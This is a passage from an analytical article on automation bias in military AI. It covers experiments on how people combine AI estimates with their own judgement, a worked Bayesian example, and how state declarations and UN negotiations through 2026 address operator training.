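When the AI was confident, people who saw its estimate were significantly less accurate than if they had simply followed it. At least 7.7% of their wrong answers came from badly combining the AI's estimate with their own information. They gave the estimate about the right weight for its quality, but gave their own information too much weight because they were overconfident in it. An earlier study that Agarwal worked on traced the same failure to too little confidence in the AI, so the cause probably varies with the task and the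 people.

Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident. This had only a small effect on the quality of their own information in this experiment, but it could matter more in a military setting, because an alert human is most needed when the AI is highly confident and wrong.

Suppose an AI reports a 90% chance that a vehicle is hostile, but a scout glimpses the vehicle and judges it friendly. Such glimpses are right 60% of the time, and the scout's errors are independent of the AI's. Bayes' rule then gives an 86% chance that the vehicle is hostile. A scout who believes that such glimpses are right 95% of the time will put the chance at 32%.

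Suppose this scout and an over-trusting commander both take a course on automation bias that persuades them to treat an AI's "90%" as 75%. The commander had been 90% sure of icons that were right 70% of the time, so the course removes most of that error. But the scout's estimate falls from 32% to 14%, even further from the correct 86%. The scout needed instead to learn how often brief glimpses are wrong. Measuring only commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, would miss this harm, because the scout would make fewer of them while also rejecting more good advice.

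Before choosing a remedy, an armed force therefore has to find out whether its operators misjudge the AI's reliability or their own. It needs to test them on cases where the AI is right and they are wrong, as well as the reverse, and ask them separately how reliable they think the AI is and how reliable they think they are.

Agarwal and colleagues found a different solution for fact-checking. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's estimate. Withholding the estimate in those cases made almost no difference. When people had to make every decision, seeing the estimate helped significantly, and three broad levels of probability worked about as well as exact figures. In a second round of the experiment, accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction for all five policies tested.

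This policy is much harder to defend for weapons. A wrong fact-check doesn't kill anyone, and the result depends on an AI whose confidence matches its accuracy. An enemy who learns to disguise vehicles from the software can break that match, possibly without lowering the confidence the software displays.

### What states have agreed about automation bias

Governments have adopted the general aim of reducing automation bias but have set no measure of success. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a non-binding statement from 2023, had the support of nearly 60 countries by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues report that it urges states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make judgements that suit the context and "mitigate the risk of automation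 bias".

The UN talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the expert group's 2023 report already called for adequate training of human operators.

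The group's later drafts mention automation bias by name. In May 2025 the provisional text included measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" it. By December, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) instead referred to measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The change may only be a matter of drafting, but detecting a bias requires measuring it, whereas a state could claim to prevent it by giving lectures, without measuring anything. The December draft also calls for realistic simulations and operator training, during which the bias could be measured.

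In September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged negotiators to keep the draft's references to preventing and mitigating bias, and its provisions to make autonomous weapons traceable and explainable. Such provisions could support records of where information came from and explanations of what the software did with it. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said in a statement on the group's final report that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument, and that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

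The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that countries agreed on 21 November 2026 to work towards an international agreement on these weapons. Most states favoured a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were among those reluctant to accept one. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft the text and that its legal status is undecided, so the wording on automation bias could still change.

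Even a binding agreement might not cover the commander at the ridge, because a map that shows a red icon and leaves the decision to an officer is not an autonomous weapon, however much the officer depends on it. The *Political Declaration* applies to military AI more broadly, so it would cover the map if AI had produced the icon, but not if the network had simply relayed a scout's mistake.
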